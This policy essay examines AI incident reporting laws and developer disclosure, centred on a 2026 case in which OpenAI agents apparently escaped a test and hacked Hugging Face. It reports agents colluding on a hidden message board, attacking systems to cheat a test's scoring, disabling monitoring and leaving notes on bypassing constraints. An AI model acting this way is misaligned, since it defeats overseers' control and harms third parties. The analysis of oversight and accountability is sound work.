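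California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that never searches its records for agents that have gone outside a test won't discover these incidents, so it won't miss the deadline. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as running programs or using websites.) *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic, for instance, reported that some of its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Much of the evidence was presumably already in company records, but developers looked for it only after a scandal at a competitor.

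The victim of an incident can be unable to tell which AI system caused it. The company that OpenAI's agents attacked could see that an autonomous agent was probably responsible but did not know which model was driving it, as the blogger harmoniousdiscourse recounts in *The Courtesy Regime*. OpenAI identified the model five days later. If it had kept quiet, the victim would have had no developer to name in a complaint. Article 73 also gives the provider influence over timing. The provider must report immediately once it establishes that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it, but it runs the investigation that establishes this. It must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, which limits how long it can investigate first. It can also send an incomplete report first and the rest later, according to the guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*.

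The company then decides whether the event is serious enough to report. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) complains that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. A hiring tool that discriminates against older applicants might well breach laws that protect fundamental rights. But if the company thinks the discrimination is a small statistical quirk, it will not file a report, and the regulator has no list of unreported cases to check. American hospitals had the same problem under much older rules.

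A lawyer who reviews a draft report will want to know who could see it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so journalists cannot obtain them under that law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary, but with the information anonymised and aggregated. However, both the office and the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The attorney general is also the official who can sue the developer, and SB 53 does not bar the state from using a report against the company that filed it.

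The European Commission has tried to ease this worry by stating in its template for incidents with general-purpose models that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That gives less reassurance about the report's contents, because a description of what went wrong may still help anyone who sues. But a lawyer also has to consider the fine for not reporting. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, which makes a public denial dangerous. Outsiders can't tell how often legal advice stops a report, since companies normally keep that advice confidential.

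Even a company that files a report can choose how much to disclose. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. New York will ask for the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A single paragraph could cover all four. A California developer that later learns more may amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but is not required to review the public's.

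### The Hugging Face breach under California's law

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Their conclusion is surprising for an autonomous attack on a real company, but understandable given the text of SB 53, which lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

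One kind of reportable incident is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury. The agents might have accessed some of the many model weights that Hugging Face stores, but that would not meet this definition because nobody was hurt.

Another is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents for a time, but this does not qualify either, because it did not cause death or injury.

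SB 53 also counts harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises. The definition of that risk fits the behaviour in the breach fairly well, since it includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. But it also requires a risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The known damage at Hugging Face was far below that. If an AI system killed 50 people, the Office of Emergency Services would probably learn of it from the news well before a report arrived on day 15.

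The last kind of incident requires no injury and is the only one that leaves much room for dispute. It covers a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it does not count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit" it.

Each part of that test is open to dispute in this case. OpenAI said that its agents had bypassed internal controls, but an agent can bypass a control without deceiving anyone. The agents were also being evaluated at the time. One could argue that the exemption applies because the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, or that it doesn't because the evaluation was meant to elicit hacking of practice targets, not to see whether the agents would subvert OpenAI's own controls. The catastrophic risk is also uncertain, because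 an agent that breaks into one company on its own might be able to do much worse elsewhere, or might only have found an unusually easy target.

A developer could have argued either that this provision applied or that it did not. The developer makes that judgement first and has the best access to the evidence. If it decides not to report, the state may never learn that the provision might have applied. California's officials could discuss the Hugging Face breach only because both companies had made it public.

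The new laws in New York and Illinois would probably not have changed the result, because a 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout by AI agents so far has clearly met it. An earlier version of New York's law had a wider definition that, according to the National Law Review, covered the critical failure of technical or administrative controls and the unauthorised use of a frontier model. Agents that leave a test environment and reach the open internet fit the first description much better than anything in California's list. But the earlier version also required the prospect of enormous harm (100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage), so OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach met that definition too. New York replaced it with California's definition in March 2026, four months before the breach.

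### Why OpenAI notified the EU

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, although it does not clearly meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health. A website for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure, and the disruption was reversible. One could perhaps argue that the incident breached fundamental rights if the agents had exposed personal data, since EU law protects such data as a right, but Fischer and Presta report that most of the rogue attacks exposed none. The incident might still qualify as serious harm to property, depending on whether a compromised computer system counts as damaged property and how much damage is serious.

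Fischer and Presta therefore think the definition arguably does not cover the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that OpenAI had to report the breach but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the breach shows the need for better information-sharing rules.

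The EU also has two documents that California lacks. The first is the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission enforces the Act. The second is the code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches and which OpenAI has signed in full. A company that has promised to report cybersecurity breaches would look bad if it then argued that the statute did not require it to.

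This is probably the main reason for the different outcomes. California's definition depends on how much harm an incident did or threatened, while the EU's code and guidelines also depend on the kind of event, and a break-in at another company is a cybersecurity breach even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI had other reasons to notify. It announced its own role within days, so it had little secrecy left to protect, and the possible fine in the EU is far larger. Any claim about which reason mattered most to OpenAI would be a guess.

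Article 55 might not even have applied to the breach. Its duties begin once a provider places a model on the market, as The Next Web points out, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it had never released. But the agents also ran on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. OpenAI's legal duty could therefore depend on how much of the attack each model carried out, which only OpenAI's own logs are likely to show. The duty would be even less likely to cover an incident that involved only an unreleased model. Companies test their most capable models internally before release, so some of the incidents that regulators would most want to hear about may happen before the duty begins.

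The AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by the broadcaster Euronews. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents at all, as Constantin (2026) notes in *AI must remain under human direction*. California sued OpenAI over the breach in November, which shows that a regulator can pursue an incident nobody had to report, provided it finds out about the incident.

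OpenAI filed an EU incident report about agents that had taken over a German wiki, although the agents had stolen nothing and nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report about another security incident, called "RubyGems" after a library of software for programmers. The AI Office already knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

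There may be good reasons for the difference. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be, and OpenAI may have seen little point in filing a form when it was already talking to the people who would read it. But the difference means the number of formal reports is a poor guide to what the AI Office knows.

### Three months to learn of the Medicare breach

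In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it in September. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox.

Going by those dates, OpenAI took roughly two months to notice the breach and another month to disclose it. A reporting deadline could have shortened the delay in disclosure, but probably not the two months before it, because California's 15 days or New York's 72 hours would start only once the developer discovered the incident, and only if the incident met the definition.

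OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. Waiting is an understandable mistake, since a company that reports early may have to correct itself in public. Reporting rules can make waiting less tempting by allowing corrections. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and SB 53 lets a developer amend its report. Neither applied here, and Australia had no AI-specific reporting duty.

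As the public inbox suggests, a reporting law also has a more basic use, which is to tell companies whom to contact. California had to create a reporting channel at its Office of Emergency Services, and New York is creating a new office. Without such a contact, a developer has to guess, and its message about a serious breach may sit among routine complaints, such as those about lost insurance cards. The lack of a designated contact doesn't excuse OpenAI, because it could surely have found a way to phone the Australian government.

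Google, like OpenAI, has been slow to disclose an incident. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, according to Fischer and Presta. Google disclosed it when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

### How few incidents appear in securities filings

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must also tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is "material", which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. There is no such rule specifically for AI incidents, but a company might still mention one in its filings because it cost a lot of money or led to a lawsuit.

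In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured how often this happens. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports. They could match 307 of these to 21 companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For each incident, they searched the company's annual reports, quarterly reports and announcements of major events from the following 12 months.

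The researchers could identify only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) in the filings. For another three, the company mentioned a resulting lawsuit or investigation but did not clearly describe the incident. In 278 cases, the filings contained only general language about risks from a similar technology or a similar kind of harm. A social media company might warn that its automated systems could spread misinformation, without disclosing that they had recently done so. This language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. The researchers found nothing related to the remaining 22 incidents.

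Two of the four identified incidents involved General Motors, and the others involved Zillow and Meta. Some seem to have appeared in filings because of the money involved. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million in connection with restructuring Cruise, its driverless car company. The others mostly involved lawsuits or official investigations. None of the 70 incidents about misinformation and other content, or the 57 about errors by generative AI, appeared in a filing.

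The search seems reliable. To check it, the researchers took 40 incidents for which they had found no real disclosure, read all the relevant filings in full, and found nothing they had missed. A sample of 40 is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, the search could have missed roughly 20 more disclosures among the other incidents, and more than nine in ten incidents would still be absent from the filings.

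The 303 incidents missing from the filings do not show that companies concealed anything from investors. Companies must disclose what is material, and most of these incidents may have been too small to matter to a business the size of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which accounted for 86 of them. Chincholikar and Chawla did not judge whether any incident was material, and they stress that absence from the filings does not imply that a company broke the law. In some cases the company had only hosted someone else's content or played no clear part in the incident, but excluding them barely changed the result.

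The study also cannot show what regulators knew. Its search did not include company websites, earnings calls or announcements by regulators. A carmaker could have reported a crash to the road safety authority the same day, but if it never mentioned the crash to shareholders, the crash would count as undisclosed.

The study also cannot show whether companies are more open about worse incidents. Filings revealed, either directly or through a legal consequence, two of the 42 severe incidents (4.8%) and four of the 215 limited ones (1.9%). With so few disclosures, the difference could easily be chance. The study would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the rate for severe incidents had been about 13% or higher.

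The sample also leaves out 243 incidents because they involved private companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic both were during the period. More importantly, every incident in it had already attracted enough attention to enter a public database. Companies may see little need to tell investors what newspapers have already printed, in which case 1.3% understates their willingness to disclose. Or they may be more forthcoming about publicised incidents, in which case the rate for unpublicised ones is even lower. The sample cannot show which is true, because an incident that a company noticed, fixed and never mentioned to anyone would not be in the database.

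## What AI developers disclose by choice, and what lawsuits may change

Much of what the public knows about AI agents escaping from tests comes from developers, though no law clearly required them to disclose it. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Some incidents have victims who may disclose them, as Hugging Face did. But when an agent misbehaves only inside a developer's own systems, nobody else is in a position to notice.

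OpenAI alone decided which cases to publish, when, and in how much detail, and it could stop at any time. Readers could not tell whether the 19 published cases were nearly all of its incidents or a small part of them. A month later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said OpenAI had told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) puts the number disclosed at 28; either figure is about a third of the total.

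Outsiders can rarely work out that share. Even here, it covers only the incidents that OpenAI noticed and counts every loss of control equally. An agent that opened one forbidden web page may count as much as the attack on Hugging Face, so the unpublished two thirds could be mostly trivial. Bonta's office may not know whether they are, since it alleges that OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all the incidents.

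### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also let outsiders study some of its records of the Hugging Face breach. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company reading transcripts of each agent's actions and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received hacking tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, so that they could cheat.

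OpenAI set the period for the investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the team. Six resembled questions that METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. (It had, partly because of the impossible tasks.)

The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, or how well the company had investigated itself. It also did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which began in May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The report therefore explains in detail why the agents behaved as they did but says little about whether OpenAI had been careless, which a regulator would need to know before deciding whether to act.

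OpenAI could redact anything non-public except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed the team to publish thirty raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. As a safeguard, METR stated at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the report noting it. According to the statement, OpenAI had not.

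The team could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the breach, or search the company's systems directly, so it had to ask for data. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and supplied a larger, overlapping set of 1,196. The team then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. This check made the team less dependent on OpenAI's word, although OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

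The visit was originally planned for two days, and the investigators could return only when OpenAI invited them. Without further invitations, they would have had to work from the first 285 transcripts. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it provided about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis.

Wijk and colleagues knew that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They write that this concern affected judgment calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. Readers can't tell which sentences would have been different. Their account is some evidence that fear of deterring disclosure affects what gets published, even when the developer is being fairly open.

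One reader of the report, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents, and suggested that the law should require both for severe incidents if companies won't volunteer them. METR itself wants developers to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

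### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, used internal data that Anthropic provided to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up.

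That reason is plausible, because a competitor could learn a lot from a detailed account of what makes research faster. But the more clearly a document shows how AI is accelerating research, the more useful it is to a competitor, and the stronger the case for removing it. The public is left with METR's conclusion and only the weaker part of the evidence for it. Anthropic could also refuse to take part in another assessment, since METR has no legal power to demand one.

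### Government testers and industry sharing

Some developers voluntarily let government institutes test their models. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute does similar testing. These institutes can design their own tests, but they depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model, and a developer that dislikes the results can refuse access to its next model.

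Such tests show what a model can do, but only sometimes what has gone wrong in practice. An agreement about upcoming products might never have given government testers access to the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Government testers do sometimes come across incidents themselves. For example, Wijk and colleagues link to a report from the UK institute about unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing.

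OpenAI has tried to get legal credit for its voluntary commitments. While California was negotiating SB 53 in 2025, the company asked the governor to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #14*, objected that the federal commitment probably amounted to a few national security tests, which could not replace the transparency that SB 53 would require. This seems right for incidents, since California cannot learn from a passed test what an agent did months later.

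Developers also share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement for members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Each company decides what to contribute, and can leave the Forum. The agreement covers exchanges between companies, so a competitor could learn about a new way for agents to escape from a test without the regulator being told. The agreement may well make AI safer, but the public has no count of what members share.

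### What California's complaint is based on

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's operating company. State officials had concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not fit SB 53's reporting categories, but the suit relies on older and broader laws. One prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and the others deal with public nuisances. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that its tests were secure and closely monitored. The state still has to prove these allegations.

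The complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, which the state treats as proof of gaps in the company's monitoring. OpenAI also supplied the figure of more than 80 incidents, though to investigators rather than the public. Bonta also cites an October report in which OpenAI said its agents had disabled monitoring, and a November research paper that found more capable models harder to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

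The complaint also includes the figures of about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 attackers, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). These figures match the findings of the METR investigation, which happened only because OpenAI allowed it. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy, so they could not avoid this kind of claim by having none, but they could write a vaguer one.

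Besides information from OpenAI, the complaint mentions incidents that third parties identified and quotes a warning from current and former employees. Several state attorneys general had already drawn on leaks. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent on 4 August, quotes press reports about an agent that had left notes on how to get around OpenAI's internal constraints, and about earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. According to the letter, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the breach itself secret by staying silent.

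The state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, OpenAI offered material it had chosen to publish in place of the records the state had demanded. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes the allegation as one of obstructing the investigation.

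The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted every customer misled by a false assurance, the total could be enormous. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and is seeking court orders that could change how the company tests its models.

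### The case that the suit will make developers quieter

A lawyer at another developer might read the complaint just after the company's engineers find that an agent switched off some monitoring during an internal test. If nobody was hurt, no outsider knows, and the lawyer can make a decent argument that SB 53 doesn't require a report to the state, the company has to decide whether to publish a blog post about it anyway.

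OpenAI published such a finding in October, and Bonta used it in a lawsuit in November. The research paper may worry the lawyer even more, because it described a general problem with supervising capable models. If a paper on the limits of monitoring can be used as evidence that its publisher knew its own monitoring was inadequate, the legally safest course is to publish less research on monitoring. A company could also search its old records less thoroughly.

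Regulators and the public would know far less about agents' behaviour without the 19 cases, the METR investigation, and OpenAI's 37-page technical report, described in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Deterring any such disclosure would remove information that no compulsory report currently replaces, because the law requires so little.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. A competitor that had similar incidents but published none of them might conclude that it was right to keep them private.

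### The case that disclosure needs consequences

Bonta's supporters can reply that OpenAI was much less open than it looked. The company announced its role in the Hugging Face attack after the victim had made the attack public. It picked the dates that METR examined and kept its safeguards and remediation plans out of the investigation. It published about a third of the incidents it later acknowledged to the state. A company that can choose its own cases, questions and redactions can look candid while withholding whatever would embarrass it most.

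If a disclosure has no consequences, publishing it may be good for business. The company gets credit for honesty and can describe the failure in its own words, without having to change anything. A company that reports its failures in detail but never fixes them doesn't deserve much praise for transparency.

On this view, the lesson for developers is not to make assurances they can't keep and not to stonewall investigators. The alleged wrongs are unsafe testing and misleading the public, so the suit does not penalise OpenAI for publishing as such. Through its investigation, the state also obtained a figure of more than 80 incidents, which OpenAI had not disclosed in its voluntary publications. Legal pressure therefore increased what the state knew, at least about the number of incidents.

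Silence does not reliably protect a company either. Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits filed a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The opening allegations in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cite news reports about agents that tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Those incidents had outside victims or witnesses, so they don't show as clearly that silence fails to protect a company when an incident stays inside its own systems.

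The complaint offers support for both sides, because it uses OpenAI's publications against the company and also faults it for publishing too little. A developer could respond by disclosing more, to avoid accusations of concealment, or less, to limit what can be quoted against it. Its choice probably depends on how likely it thinks outsiders are to find out about an incident anyway.

### What has happened so far

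OpenAI kept disclosing for months while legal pressure on it grew. It invited the METR team back twice after the attorneys general sent their letter on 4 August. That month the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena that defined the incident partly by reference to OpenAI's blog post, so a voluntary announcement quickly became a basis for a compulsory demand. OpenAI still published its technical report on 26 August, more cases in the autumn, and the research paper in November.

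This is evidence that the threat of legal trouble doesn't always silence a developer immediately. Lawsuits could still discourage disclosure, because OpenAI may have published in the hope of avoiding one, and that motive is gone, or at least weaker, now that it has been sued. OpenAI was also already at the centre of a scandal, which made it much harder to stay silent than it would be for a developer that nobody suspects.

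On the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). The company almost certainly arranged this before it saw the complaint, so it may be responding to the investigation but is unlikely to be responding to the suit. Pusateri also said that OpenAI would continue to share information with Bonta's office, but a defendant would probably say that even if it planned to publish less.

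In August, before California opened its investigation, OpenAI argued that the state should toughen its law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, not just report them, according to Fortune (2026). Such a rule would also bind OpenAI's competitors, reducing the disadvantage of being the only company that looks for incidents and admits them. Smaller competitors might find it harder to afford.

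By early December the suit was less than three weeks old, and it was far too soon to tell which side is right. OpenAI took weeks or months to publish its cases from May and June, so a developer that decided in November to keep quiet would look the same for now as one still investigating.

### Evidence that could decide between them

As with the public incident databases, a raw count of published incidents will not be enough, because a drop could mean that agents have become safer or that lawyers have become more cautious about disclosure. The share of known incidents that a developer publishes would be more informative, but calculating it requires the full list, which California has been trying to obtain. Small numbers will also make changes hard to detect. If a later investigation found 40 incidents and the developer had published 10 of them, the share would be 25%, down from about 34% at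 OpenAI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Incidents without outside victims deserve the most attention, because a developer can realistically keep them secret. If developers stop publishing these incidents but still admit attacks on other companies, the suit is probably discouraging disclosure. If the published share of these incidents rises at several developers, including ones that nobody has sued, the threat of consequences is probably encouraging it.

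The terms that developers offer outside investigators may also indicate whether lawsuits are reducing disclosure. METR could record whether the next company sets a narrower period, allows fewer quotations or refuses access altogether. Fewer research papers about monitoring failures would also be worrying, especially if employees said privately that lawyers had stopped them from publishing.

How the case ends could matter more than Bonta's decision to bring it. A settlement that credited OpenAI for what it had published, while penalising it for what it withheld from the subpoena, would give developers more reason to disclose than one that treated every publication as an admission. From January, that effect will be harder to judge, because new laws in New York and Illinois will require developers to report some incidents they might otherwise have disclosed by choice.

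## When it pays to report one's own failure

A lawyer deciding whether a developer should disclose an incident that no outsider knows about has to compare the consequences of disclosing it with those of staying silent, and a simple model makes the comparison exact.

Suppose the regulator catches a firm that stays silent about a failure with probability p, and the firm then loses F. Silence costs the firm pF on average. If reporting costs R, the firm should report whenever R is at most pF. F and R include everything the firm loses, such as fines, legal bills and customers. For example, if F is $10 million and the chance of being caught is one in five, silence costs $2 million on average, so the firm should report if reporting costs $2 million or less.

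A regulator that wants more reports can therefore try to catch more of the firms that stay silent, punish those firms more harshly, or reduce the penalty for firms that come forward. The last option is not necessarily lenient.

### Why a discount can leave deterrence intact

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models people deciding whether to commit a harmful act. An authority examines a random share of them and fines the guilty, so a person commits the act only if the benefit is at least the expected fine. The authority then lets anyone who confesses pay the expected fine for certain and avoid examination. The same people commit the act, because its expected cost hasn't changed, but the authority no longer has to examine those who confess.

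Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 firms have broken a rule. A regulator that examines 200 firms at random will find about 60 of the offenders and fine them 10 each, collecting 600. If it instead fines firms that confess only 2, all 300 offenders confess and pay the same 600. The regulator keeps examining one in five of the other 700 firms, which takes 140 examinations instead of 200. It could also still examine 200 firms, which would raise the chance of catching an offender that doesn't confess from 20% to 29%.

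The regulator finds nothing in those 140 examinations, because every offender has confessed. It has to carry them out anyway, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to confess. Kaplow and Shavell point out that if examiners sometimes make mistakes, the only people they punish for hiding an offence are innocent.

The result assumes that offenders know what they did and how likely the regulator is to catch them, and that the regulator sets the discount to match that likelihood and honours it. The argument is stronger if firms dislike risk, because confessing replaces an uncertain penalty with a fixed one. It is weaker if confessions are expensive to process. At a one-in-five examination rate, confessions save money only if an examination costs more than four times as much as handling a payment. There may also be nothing to save when one officer watches everybody at once, since a police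 car at the roadside has to stay there even if some drivers admit in advance that they plan to speed.

Reporting one's own failure saves the most effort when people already know about the harm but not who caused it, because the report ends the search. Hugging Face was in that position until OpenAI came forward.

The discount has to be large when detection is unlikely. With a penalty of 10, the regulator must take off 8 for firms that report if it catches one silent firm in five, but only 5 if it catches half of them. Kaplow and Shavell thought in 1994 that real discounts were often too small. They also suggested that some offenders stay silent because they don't know they broke a rule, or because they know they are less likely than most to be caught. The last group matters for AI because a developer whose agent misbehaved only inside the company's own systems knows that its risk of being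 caught is far below average. A discount designed for the average firm won't persuade it to report.

### When the firm doubts the promise

Kaplow and Shavell's regulator always charges what it promised. A real firm may wonder whether the regulator will use the report to seek the full penalty, or pass it to somebody who will. Suppose the firm believes that the regulator will keep its promise with probability q, and expects to lose L if it doesn't. (This extension is not in Kaplow and Shavell's article, and the numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates.) Reporting then costs qR + (1 − q)L on average. The firm reports if that is at most pF, which rearranges to:

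q ≥ (L − pF) / (L − R)

Here q is the firm's trust in the regulator, and the right-hand side is the minimum trust at which the firm will report. The table uses F = 10, R = 1 and L = 8.

| Chance of catching a silent firm (p) | Average cost of silence (pF) | Trust needed to report |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | No amount is enough |
| 10% | 1 | 100% |
| 20% | 2 | 86% |
| 50% | 5 | 43% |
| 80% | 8 | None |

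If the regulator has a 5% chance of discovering a failure itself, firms won't report even to a regulator they fully trust, because reporting costs them 1 when the regulator keeps its promise and silence costs 0.5. At 80%, a firm might as well report even to a regulator it doesn't trust at all, since a broken promise costs it no more than silence. Trust affects the decision only between those extremes, and firms need more of it when the regulator is less likely to discover failures itself.

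Reporting a violation can be expensive for a firm even when the regulator had almost no chance of finding it. The Coors brewery in Colorado paid for a costly review of its own operations and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapour (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000, *Environmental Self-Auditing*). When Coors disclosed the finding, the state health department used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines. Colorado later became one of 21 states that protect such internal audits from being used as evidence, in some cases with immunity for problems that the firm finds and fixes.

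The formula can also be used to compare remedies. At p = 20%, waiving the charge for reporting (R = 0) lowers the required trust from 86% to 75%. Halving the loss from a broken promise, from 8 to 4, lowers it to 67%. So a regulator that already offers a generous discount may gain more by limiting what anyone can do with a report. It could do this with a *safe harbour*, a rule that shields those who report promptly from some or all penalties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that systems for reporting AI incidents may work better when combined with safe harbours or other incentives. A safe harbour written into law helps more than an official's assurance, because the next official can't simply withdraw it. But it also has to protect the firm from others who could use the report against it. If a lawsuit by customers would add a loss of 3 even when the regulator keeps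 its word, the firm's loss from reporting is 4 instead of 1, and at p = 20% it stays silent however much it trusts the regulator.

Heavier fines for silence probably have only a limited effect on the required trust. Doubling F to 20 lowers it to 57% if L stays at 8. But a regulator that breaks its promise would probably charge the firm the full fine, so L would rise with F. If L equals F, the required trust at p = 20% never falls below 80%, however large the fine.

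### How silence makes more silence

So far p has been fixed, but reports can help a regulator catch firms that stay silent. They free examiners to look elsewhere, as in the example of the 1,000 firms, and show them what to look for. If one hospital reported that a dosing tool fails for kidney patients, the FDA could ask every other hospital that bought the tool about the same failure.

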